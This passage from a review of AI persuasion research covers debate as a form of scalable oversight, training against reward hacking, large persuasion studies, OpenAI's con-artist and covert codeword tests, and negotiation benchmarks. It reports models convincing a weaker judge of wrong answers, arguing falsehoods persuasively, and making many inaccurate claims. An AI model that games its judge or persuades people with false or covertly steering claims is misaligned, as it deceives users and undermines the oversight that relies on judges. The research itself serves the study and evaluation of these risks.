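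Here E₁ is the debater's rating and E₂ is its opponent's. A debater rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

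Making consultants more persuasive instead made judges less accurate. The consultants became relatively better at defending wrong answers, and they had no opponent to point out passages they had left out.

The result for debate depends on the setting. The debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they had read the story, so the judge could learn a lot from their quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The models' developers had also trained them in ways that tend to encourage honesty, so a more deceptive model might argue more successfully for false answers.

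### A persuasive win and a correct verdict

A debater's win rate and the judge's accuracy measure different things even when they come from the same debates. Let c be how often a debater wins when it defends the right answer, and w how often it wins when it defends the wrong one. If it defends each equally often, then

win rate = (c + w) / 2

judge accuracy = (c + (1 − w)) / 2

The judge is correct when the debater wins with the right answer or loses with the wrong one. Winning with a wrong answer therefore raises the debater's win rate but lowers the judge's accuracy. The table gives invented figures for a debater before training and after two kinds of training.

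| | Wins with right answer | Wins with wrong answer | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Training that mainly helps true claims | 95% | 45% | 70% | 75% |
| Training that mainly helps false claims | 85% | 75% | 80% | 55% |

Both kinds of training make the debater more persuasive, but the kind that raises its win rate more makes the judge much less accurate. A debater that won every time would reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Khan and colleagues' debaters followed the pattern in the middle row, and their consultants followed the pattern in the last row.

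A model's win rate in debates against its own copy is always 50%, however accurate the judge is, just as a model negotiating with its own copy gets half the pie on average. The 76% judge accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't measure whether the model could beat a person. Nor can we tell from Llama 3.1's 51.2% win rate whether its arguments led raters to the truth.

The quality of an argument can differ from its power to persuade. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated subjective questions and were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured. But in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments against those positions were rated higher for quality, particularly for clarity and relevance. When the debaters took turns, judges favoured whichever one spoke second, so a test that always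 let the same model go second would overstate its skill.

### What later experiments found

Results before Khan and colleagues' study were mixed. On the same set of comprehension questions, short debates between people did not help judges. Longer debates with strong human debaters helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Later work has mostly tried to find out when debate helps.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate was better than consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer, but consultancy is easy to beat in that setup because the consultant argues for a falsehood half of the time. Judges did better with debate than when they answered the question alone if the debaters had read a text hidden from the judge.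 The results were mixed when the debaters had no such advantage.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether adding a critic helps a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's work. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge saw everything the debaters saw. For three of five combinations of models, the judge was significantly more accurate with a critic than when it heard only the first model defend its solution. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions.

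In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Removing the later rounds of replies made no measurable difference, so the judge benefited from one good objection, not a long exchange. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but their explanation would account for some of the earlier failures.

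Debate has helped human judges even when no text was hidden from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Reading AI debates raised their accuracy in judging factual claims by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

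The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The judges started almost 9 points below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by that much if the debate had only led them to guess at random. The percentages also imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, too few to show that 57.6% is reliably better than guessing. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

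Language models benefited less consistently. When Carro and colleagues gave them no false beliefs to start with, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the change was not quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so the debates led it to abandon many correct answers.

### Training a model to win

If persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, training models to win debates might make them more truthful. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about a text the judge could not see, and judges became more accurate.

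Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve mathematics problems, with the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as its only reward. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a debate, the judge approved more and more solutions while the proportion that were correct fell. The model was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

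When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's assessments stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not decline afterward. Training on the correct answers themselves produced 77.3% accuracy, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's length. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

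## What do conversational persuasion benchmarks measure and find?

Conversational persuasion benchmarks measure how far a chat moves one listener's opinion, without an opposing debater for the persuader to answer. The listener rates a statement before and after the chat, and a program randomly assigns each listener to either a persuader or an active control chat. Researchers then compare the two groups' final ratings, adjusting for each person's initial rating.

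Suppose the statement is that Britain should build more nuclear power stations, and the average ratings are as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with a persuader | 44 | 57 |
| Active control | 46 | 48 |

The first group rose by 13 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any arguments, so 13 is too high an estimate of the effect. The 9-point gap between the groups at the end is too low an estimate, because the first group happened to start 2 points behind. If a person who starts 1 point lower usually finishes 0.8 points lower, the first group would have finished 1.6 points behind without any persuasion. The estimated effect is therefore 9 + 1.6 = 10.6 percentage points (pp).

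Like the totals in an audience vote, this average doesn't show how many people changed sides. It would be the same whether everyone moved by 10.6 points or one person in five moved by 53 and the rest didn't move. In the first case, someone who began at 30 would still disagree with the statement.

The active control also doesn't account for people who give an answer just to be polite, since only those who hear arguments can guess which answer the researchers might want. Researchers can check for this by asking them again months later.

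### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study of this kind is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversations averaged 9 minutes and shifted people's views more than a 200-word message by the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

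The table shows how much various changes to a model added to its persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

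The first figure comes from a line fitted through all the models. The gain was similar, at 1.8 pp, among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained by their own methods. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger.

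The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

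Personal information had a small effect regardless of how the researchers supplied it. In the GPT-4 debates described earlier, by contrast, only the version with personal data clearly did better than a human opponent. The estimate here comes from far more people, and its confidence interval is narrow (0.2 to 0.6 percentage points).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared eight prompts. The simplest was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt that stressed facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for the simple prompt. Two techniques from political campaigning, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple prompt. Moral reframing means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

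### More claims, less accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count fact-checkable claims, whether true or false. Another model then searched the web and rated the accuracy of 466,769 of them. Its ratings agreed well with the professionals', with a correlation of 0.84. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 percentage points. Conversations of this kind contained 22 claims on average,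 and 30% of those claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, conversations averaged about 6 claims, with 16% inaccurate.

These results could mean that false claims persuade better, or only that a model makes more mistakes when it produces many claims. The researchers tested this by telling one model to invent information, which did not make it more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how well lying persuades. Stronger evidence comes from the study as a whole, where inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

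Imitating successful conversations made the open models about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged.

### When persuader and listener both have money at stake

Comparisons between language models and human persuaders have had conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to the context of each study. One weakness of many comparisons is that the human persuaders had little reason to try hard.

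In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, including trivia and forecasts of future events. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Some quiz takers chatted with a person, some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some worked alone.

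Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the paid human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. Someone who ignored the persuader would have agreed with it on about half of the questions by chance. Claude's influence, at 17.5 percentage points above 50%, was about 1.8 times the humans' 9.9 points.

Because the questions had correct answers, the researchers could also see whether the advice helped. People working alone answered 70.2% correctly. The table gives the percentage for those who received advice.

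| Persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Paid human | 78.0 | 62.4 |

Claude helped more when it told the truth and did more harm when it did not. Because the two effects nearly cancel out, people with either kind of persuader averaged about as many correct answers over a whole quiz as people working alone.

Claude's lead was largest at the start, when quiz takers were about 13 percentage points more likely to follow it than to follow a person. The lead shrank by about a point with each question, and the decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers who had plainly seen through a false argument later followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who saw through a human persuader showed no similar drop,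 which is evidence against the explanation that these quiz takers were harder to persuade from the outset. They seem to have learned to distrust Claude, which a benchmark with one conversation per person would not detect.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3. Overall, quiz takers did not follow the model significantly more often than those in the first experiment had followed the humans, though it was better than the humans at promoting wrong answers. This comparison is less reliable because the two experiments had different participants.

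### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the quiz, Claude beat ordinary people who had a reason to try. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also beat experts. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments, the researchers told the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study.

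| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary people recruited online |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters who had used a coaching tool |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers |

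The experts could research the issues beforehand and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

In the first experiment, AI beat the elite debaters by 6.0 percentage points. The gap is 4.6 points when the debaters' result from that experiment is compared with the AI average across the first three experiments. The 6.0 figure is the fairer measure of the gap in the first experiment, because people were randomly assigned to talk to AI or a debater over the same period. The 4.6 figure covers a wider range of AI results, but differences between the experiments can affect it.

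The canvassers moved people by 6.9 percentage points (pp) compared with the active control, and AI beat them by a further 5.9 pp. The researchers found no individual human persuader who did better than AI. They also found very little variation within each group and detected none among the elite debaters, although with about 18 conversations per debater they could easily have missed modest differences in skill.

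In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on information, so a neglect of personal methods does not explain why the humans lost.

### Donations to Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, persuadees could give away part of a £1 bonus. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Before deciding how much to give, persuadees talked with one of the canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6 or with the active control. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

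Compared with the control group, people who talked with Claude gave an extra 21.3% of the bonus (about 21 pence), and people who talked with a canvasser gave an extra 6.6% (about 7 pence). Claude persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, but the bigger difference was in how much the donors gave.

The canvassers were raising money for a familiar cause, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result. But they could not use their voices or faces, and the people they asked were giving away a small sum they had just received. The comparison with negotiation will need to address whether opinions and actions respond to the same methods.

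### Why did the AI win?

AI messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences in length and speed explained the AI's lead. They coached the debaters, slowed down some of the AI systems, and shortened those systems' messages.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. Unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points. The gap had been 6.0 points in the first experiment, so coaching may have helped, but the AI may also have performed differently in the two experiments.

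For the restricted AI, the researchers set a target of 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds. The models did not follow the length instruction exactly, so a program recalculated it each day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the fraction of conversations already collected. If 40% are complete and the AI's average is 60 words, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The AI's final average was 55 words. This AI did 4.2 percentage points worse than the unrestricted AI, which put it level with the coached debaters.

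The restriction removed the AI's advantage, but it changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered more. The chat interface may also have exaggerated the normal difference between people and AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers to common objections would be faster.

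Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because its longer, faster replies let it make more claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 12 claims to 36 should add about as much persuasion as going from 4 to 12. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was small and no longer significant.

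The persuadees' ratings fit this account. When the researchers restricted the AI, its scores for argument strength and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points. Scores for making people feel understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much.

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75). Persuadees also seemed largely unable to recognise falsehoods, since their sense that the persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

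A fit of 0.89 is high, but it doesn't prove that making more claims caused more persuasion. It is based on 13 group averages, and groups that made more claims also tended to write more and reply faster. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but nobody varied the claims while keeping the length fixed. Receptiveness could also partly explain the number of claims, since persuadees could leave after two turns and receptive ones might have stayed longer and heard more. The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is even weaker evidence, because a persuader who makes more claims usually also makes a larger number of accurate ones.

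The 2025 study found the same pattern in a larger and more varied set of conditions, but the number of claims explained only 44% of the variation. Even if adding claims makes a message more persuasive, the reason could be that each claim adds a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or that people take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people messages of equal length that contain many claims, a few claims, or one claim chosen to suit them.

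Liu and colleagues had instead proposed that confident wording helped Claude persuade people in their quiz. Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and this statistically accounted for part of its advantage. In the 2026 study, AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders did but was still more persuasive. Confident wording may help in a short exchange about a trivia question, but it can't explain the AI's advantage over experts.

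### What remains after ten months

Two follow-ups measured how long the effects lasted. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their persuadees again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same issues, a median of ten months after the conversation. The table gives the effects for this group in percentage points.

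| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| AI's advantage | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Only the AI's effect was still distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The human persuaders may have had a lasting effect too small for the study to detect.

An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from persuadees telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of the change had faded, including most of the AI's advantage over people. A campaign that used AI to win support in January could not count on having much of it in November unless it talked to the same people again. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and the quiz results suggest people may grow more resistant if they catch the AI in a falsehood.

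About four and a half months later, persuadees from the fourth experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it away. The researchers detected no effect of the earlier conversation on these donations, whether it had been with Claude or a canvasser.

The people in these studies had also agreed to take part for pay, and few voters would choose to spend as long discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. AI's advantage appeared in 45 of 49 subgroups of persuaded participants, but the human persuaders were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

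### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI used other kinds of persuasion tests to assess the risks of new models. Its *o3-mini system card*, a safety report on a model from January 2025, describes three of the best known.

ChangeMyView is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies and had models write their own replies. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. A model's percentile score is the chance that one of its replies gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about 80 and 90%.

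The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, much as a debate judge does. They did not have to hold the opinion under attack, and they did not rate their own views before and after, so their judgments do not measure whether a reply changed anyone's mind.

In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from GPT-4o, which is told to imagine it has just received $100 and to be rational about spending it. OpenAI ran the game 1,000 times for each model and recorded how often the con artist got any money and what share of the available money it got. The two scores can rank models differently. A version of o3-mini without its safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the money, or about $11 per payment.

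OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) explains a similar split between how often models got paid and how much money they obtained. GPT-4.5 got paid in 57% of games, more often than the other models compared, because it asked for very little: "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." OpenAI's research agent, deep research, obtained more money in total, 21% of what was available.

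MakeMeSay is a word game in which one model tries to steer GPT-4o into saying a secret codeword, such as "crate". The model wins if GPT-4o says the word first and cannot guess afterwards what the codeword was. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games, and deep research won 24%. The test measures covert steering more than argument, since GPT-4o says the word without being convinced of anything.

OpenAI no longer rates its models on persuasion. Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI rated both o3-mini and GPT-4.5 "medium" in that category. In the GPT-4.5 report, OpenAI had already left out the ChangeMyView test and said it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence operations also depend on factors other than persuasive writing, such as how widely a message is distributed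 and how often people see it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) cut the tracked categories to three and removed persuasion. OpenAI said its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the first version's inclusion of persuasion had been a strength other companies' policies lacked. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

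OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may still run its persuasion tests internally, but it no longer uses them to set a published risk level. The company has released the code for MakeMePay, so other researchers can continue to use it.

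## Which skills do these tasks exercise?

Getting a good deal, winning a debate or changing someone's opinion can each depend on several skills. To separate these skills, researchers have built tests that hold most of a conversation fixed, or that record what a model estimates and calculates during it.

### Inferring what the other side wants

A bargainer who knows the other party's limit can make an offer just inside it. When two language models negotiate, researchers can't tell whether a poor result came from a bad guess about that limit or from a difficult opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, therefore introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a model haggles over a single price with a program instead of another model.

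The program has three hidden values: its limit, its urgency (a number from 0 to 1) and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas use these values, the offers so far and the time left to determine how likely the program is to accept an offer and how far it concedes. GPT-5.2 puts each decision into words but cannot change it. In every round, the tested model makes its move and reports its estimates of the three hidden values, and the researchers compare these estimates with the true values.

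The formulas in TERMS-Bench respond to the tested model's offers, not its wording, so the benchmark measures bargaining with almost no persuasion.

Each of thirteen models played 1,800 negotiations. Twelve of them closed at least 95% of the deals that could benefit both sides, so the deal rate barely separates them. They differed much more in the share of the available surplus they gained, which ranged from 52% to 69%. The table shows results for five of the models and for a simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

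| | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus | Error in estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 0.271 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0.251 |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | – |

The last column averages a model's errors about the limit, the urgency and the stance, so lower is better. This average poorly predicts a model's share of the surplus. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates of the thirteen models but only the ninth-largest share. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were the least accurate, slightly worse than GPT-4o mini's, but its share was more than three times GPT-4o mini's. For every leading model, the error stayed level or grew over ten rounds of talks, although each round brought new evidence.

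Some versions of the program sent messages that reflected its hidden stance, while others revealed little about it. All thirteen models did worse when the messages were informative, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. When they replaced the invented prices with real Amazon price data, this loss shrank for all eleven models they retested, by a median of 4 percentage points. A public reference price may make a model less dependent on the other side's tone.

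The researchers then gave the models help to find out why they fell short of a calculated best strategy. In one version, a model received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to each possible type, given the same offers and messages. In another, it received the true type. This splits the gap into three parts, where U is the average payoff:

inference = U(with probabilities) − U(without help)

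uncertainty = U(with true type) − U(with probabilities)

control = U(best strategy) − U(with true type)

Suppose a model earns 60 dollars without help, 64 when given the probabilities and 80 when given the true type, while the best strategy earns 100. Of the 40-dollar shortfall, 4 dollars come from poor inference, 16 from uncertainty that would remain even with perfect inference, and 20 from poor decisions with full information.

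Giving the models perfect inference, as a list of probabilities, helped surprisingly little. It closed 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it made GPT-4o mini slightly worse. Control accounted for 98% of GPT-4o mini's gap, so it bargained badly even when given the program's limit. Uncertainty was the largest part of the gap for the stronger models. That isn't necessarily a weakness, because the true type includes facts that no bargainer could work out from the talks. The probabilities may have helped so little because the models already infer well enough, or because they can't use a list of probabilities well.

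### Planning around a listener

A persuader has to find out what the listener knows and wants, then choose what to say. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's minds theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (2025) introduced MindGames, a multi-step persuasion task, to test whether models can use such reasoning to plan.

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), compares human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The persuader tries to win over a target and can disclose facts about a set of proposals to do so. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader knows the target's state of mind from the start. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to find it out. A persuader that does well only in the revealed condition can use information about the target but fails to get it.

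In a tightly controlled first experiment, people beat o3 in the hidden condition. In two more realistic experiments, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, and it made fewer appeals to the target's state of mind than in the first. In the hidden condition of every experiment, o3 disclosed more information than people did and referred less to what the target thought or wanted.

The results suggest that real listeners can be persuaded without much planning around their views. This fits the finding from the conversational benchmarks that persuaders who make more claims change people's views more, since a model can make many claims without knowing which ones matter to the listener. A high score on a conversational benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model understands its listener.

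*Cattle Trade*, a benchmark based on the card game Kuhhandel, tests planning over a longer period. Its games last 50 to 60 turns and combine auctions, hidden-information trades and deceptive offers. In 33 games among six leading models, the successful models made higher offers in trades and more often used their right to buy. Models that relied purely on bluffing did worse. The game doesn't isolate planning, because a player also has to value the cards and manage its money.

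### Choosing what to reveal

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who must report whatever his investigation finds, shows how much a persuader can gain just by choosing which evidence to produce. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. She acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts the 30 who are guilty if the investigation is perfect.

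The prosecutor does better with an imperfect test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works. When it incriminates someone, she knows the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, because 30 of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, and she convicts. When it clears someone, she knows that person is innocent. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, half of them wrongly, although nobody has lied to her and she has reasoned correctly.

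The prosecutor cannot get more than 60. The judge's beliefs after the test must average out to the 30% she started with, as they do here:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

The judge convicts only when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 50%. If she convicted 70 defendants in 100, her average belief across all 100 would be at least 35%, which is too high. In general, when the initial probability of guilt p is below 50%, the best test leads to conviction in a fraction 2p of cases. At 10% the prosecutor can get 20 convictions in 100, and at 45% he can get 90. At 50% or above, the judge would convict everyone without any evidence, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain. Persuasion is most valuable when the listener is undecided but not yet on the persuader's side.

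The benchmark that Cheng and You built on this theory uses 475 claims from collections of human arguments to measure how far, on average, a sender model moves a listener model on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). With Llama 3.1 8B as the listener, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds, while GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. As the theory predicts, gains depended on the listener's initial confidence in the claim, and they were generally larger when that confidence was medium to high.

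The same score can also be used to train a model. Cheng and You trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B on about 2,700 examples, rewarding it for shifting the listener's view. Llama 3.1 8B was the only listener during training, but they also tested the trained model on other listeners. The table gives the average gains over three rounds for one of their two training methods.

| Listener | Before training | After training |
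|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The gains carried over to unfamiliar listeners, so the model had learned more than the weaknesses of a single listener. But the choice of listener mattered much more than the training. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral 7B further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B.

It is less clear that these models choose what to reveal in the way the theory describes. If a rational listener's position were directly proportional to its belief, the position would not change on average, for the same reason that the judge's average belief stays at 30%. Rounding the belief to the nearest of seven positions lets the sender gain something, as the judge's threshold does, but less than one point, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27. The listener may have underrated the claims at first or accepted arguments that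 a rational listener would have discounted. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational listeners.

Their evidence on strategy is also indirect. They found that larger models' messages became less alike as a conversation went on, and took this as a sign of adaptive disclosure. But a model could vary its messages without withholding any information.

### Calculating and reasoning

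In a job negotiation, a party has to add up what each package is worth to it. Zhu and colleagues recorded how often the models in PieArena got such calculations right, and newer models did far better than older ones. GPT-4.1 scored 5.4%, while GPT-5 scored 99.6% and GPT-5.2 100%. Grok 3 scored 15.3% and its successor, Grok 4, 93.5%.

Some models bargained reasonably well despite very poor arithmetic. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 12.0%, both ranked near the middle. A model only needs to rank two offers correctly to choose the better one. If one package is worth 80 points and another 60, a model that values them at 70 and 45 will still choose the right one.

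The errors matter more when an offer is close to the point where a party should walk away. All but four models avoided deals worse than no deal at least 99% of the time. The four included GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all had accuracy below 16%.

Scaffolding can make the arithmetic worse. In multi-issue negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8% with scaffolding, and Grok 3 mini's fell from 80.6% to 62.5%, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. The extra prompts lengthened already long instructions, which may have overloaded the two models whose accuracy fell.

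Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps in three games, which models played against their own copies in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items. In the second game, they agree on what to keep aboard a sinking balloon with a weight limit. In the third, they rearrange objects on two grids, each visible to only one player, until the grids match. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the proportion of games that players completed within the rules by the quality of the results.

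| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |

GPT-5 gained 31.4 points, a relative increase of about 51%, though the paper's abstract gives the gain as 31.4%. Its cost nearly quadrupled. For Llama, the researchers compared the ordinary model with a version that other developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which did much worse. That version often got stuck repeating itself, as did Nemotron. Qwen3's reasoning also contained loops 60% of the time, but it still led to good results.

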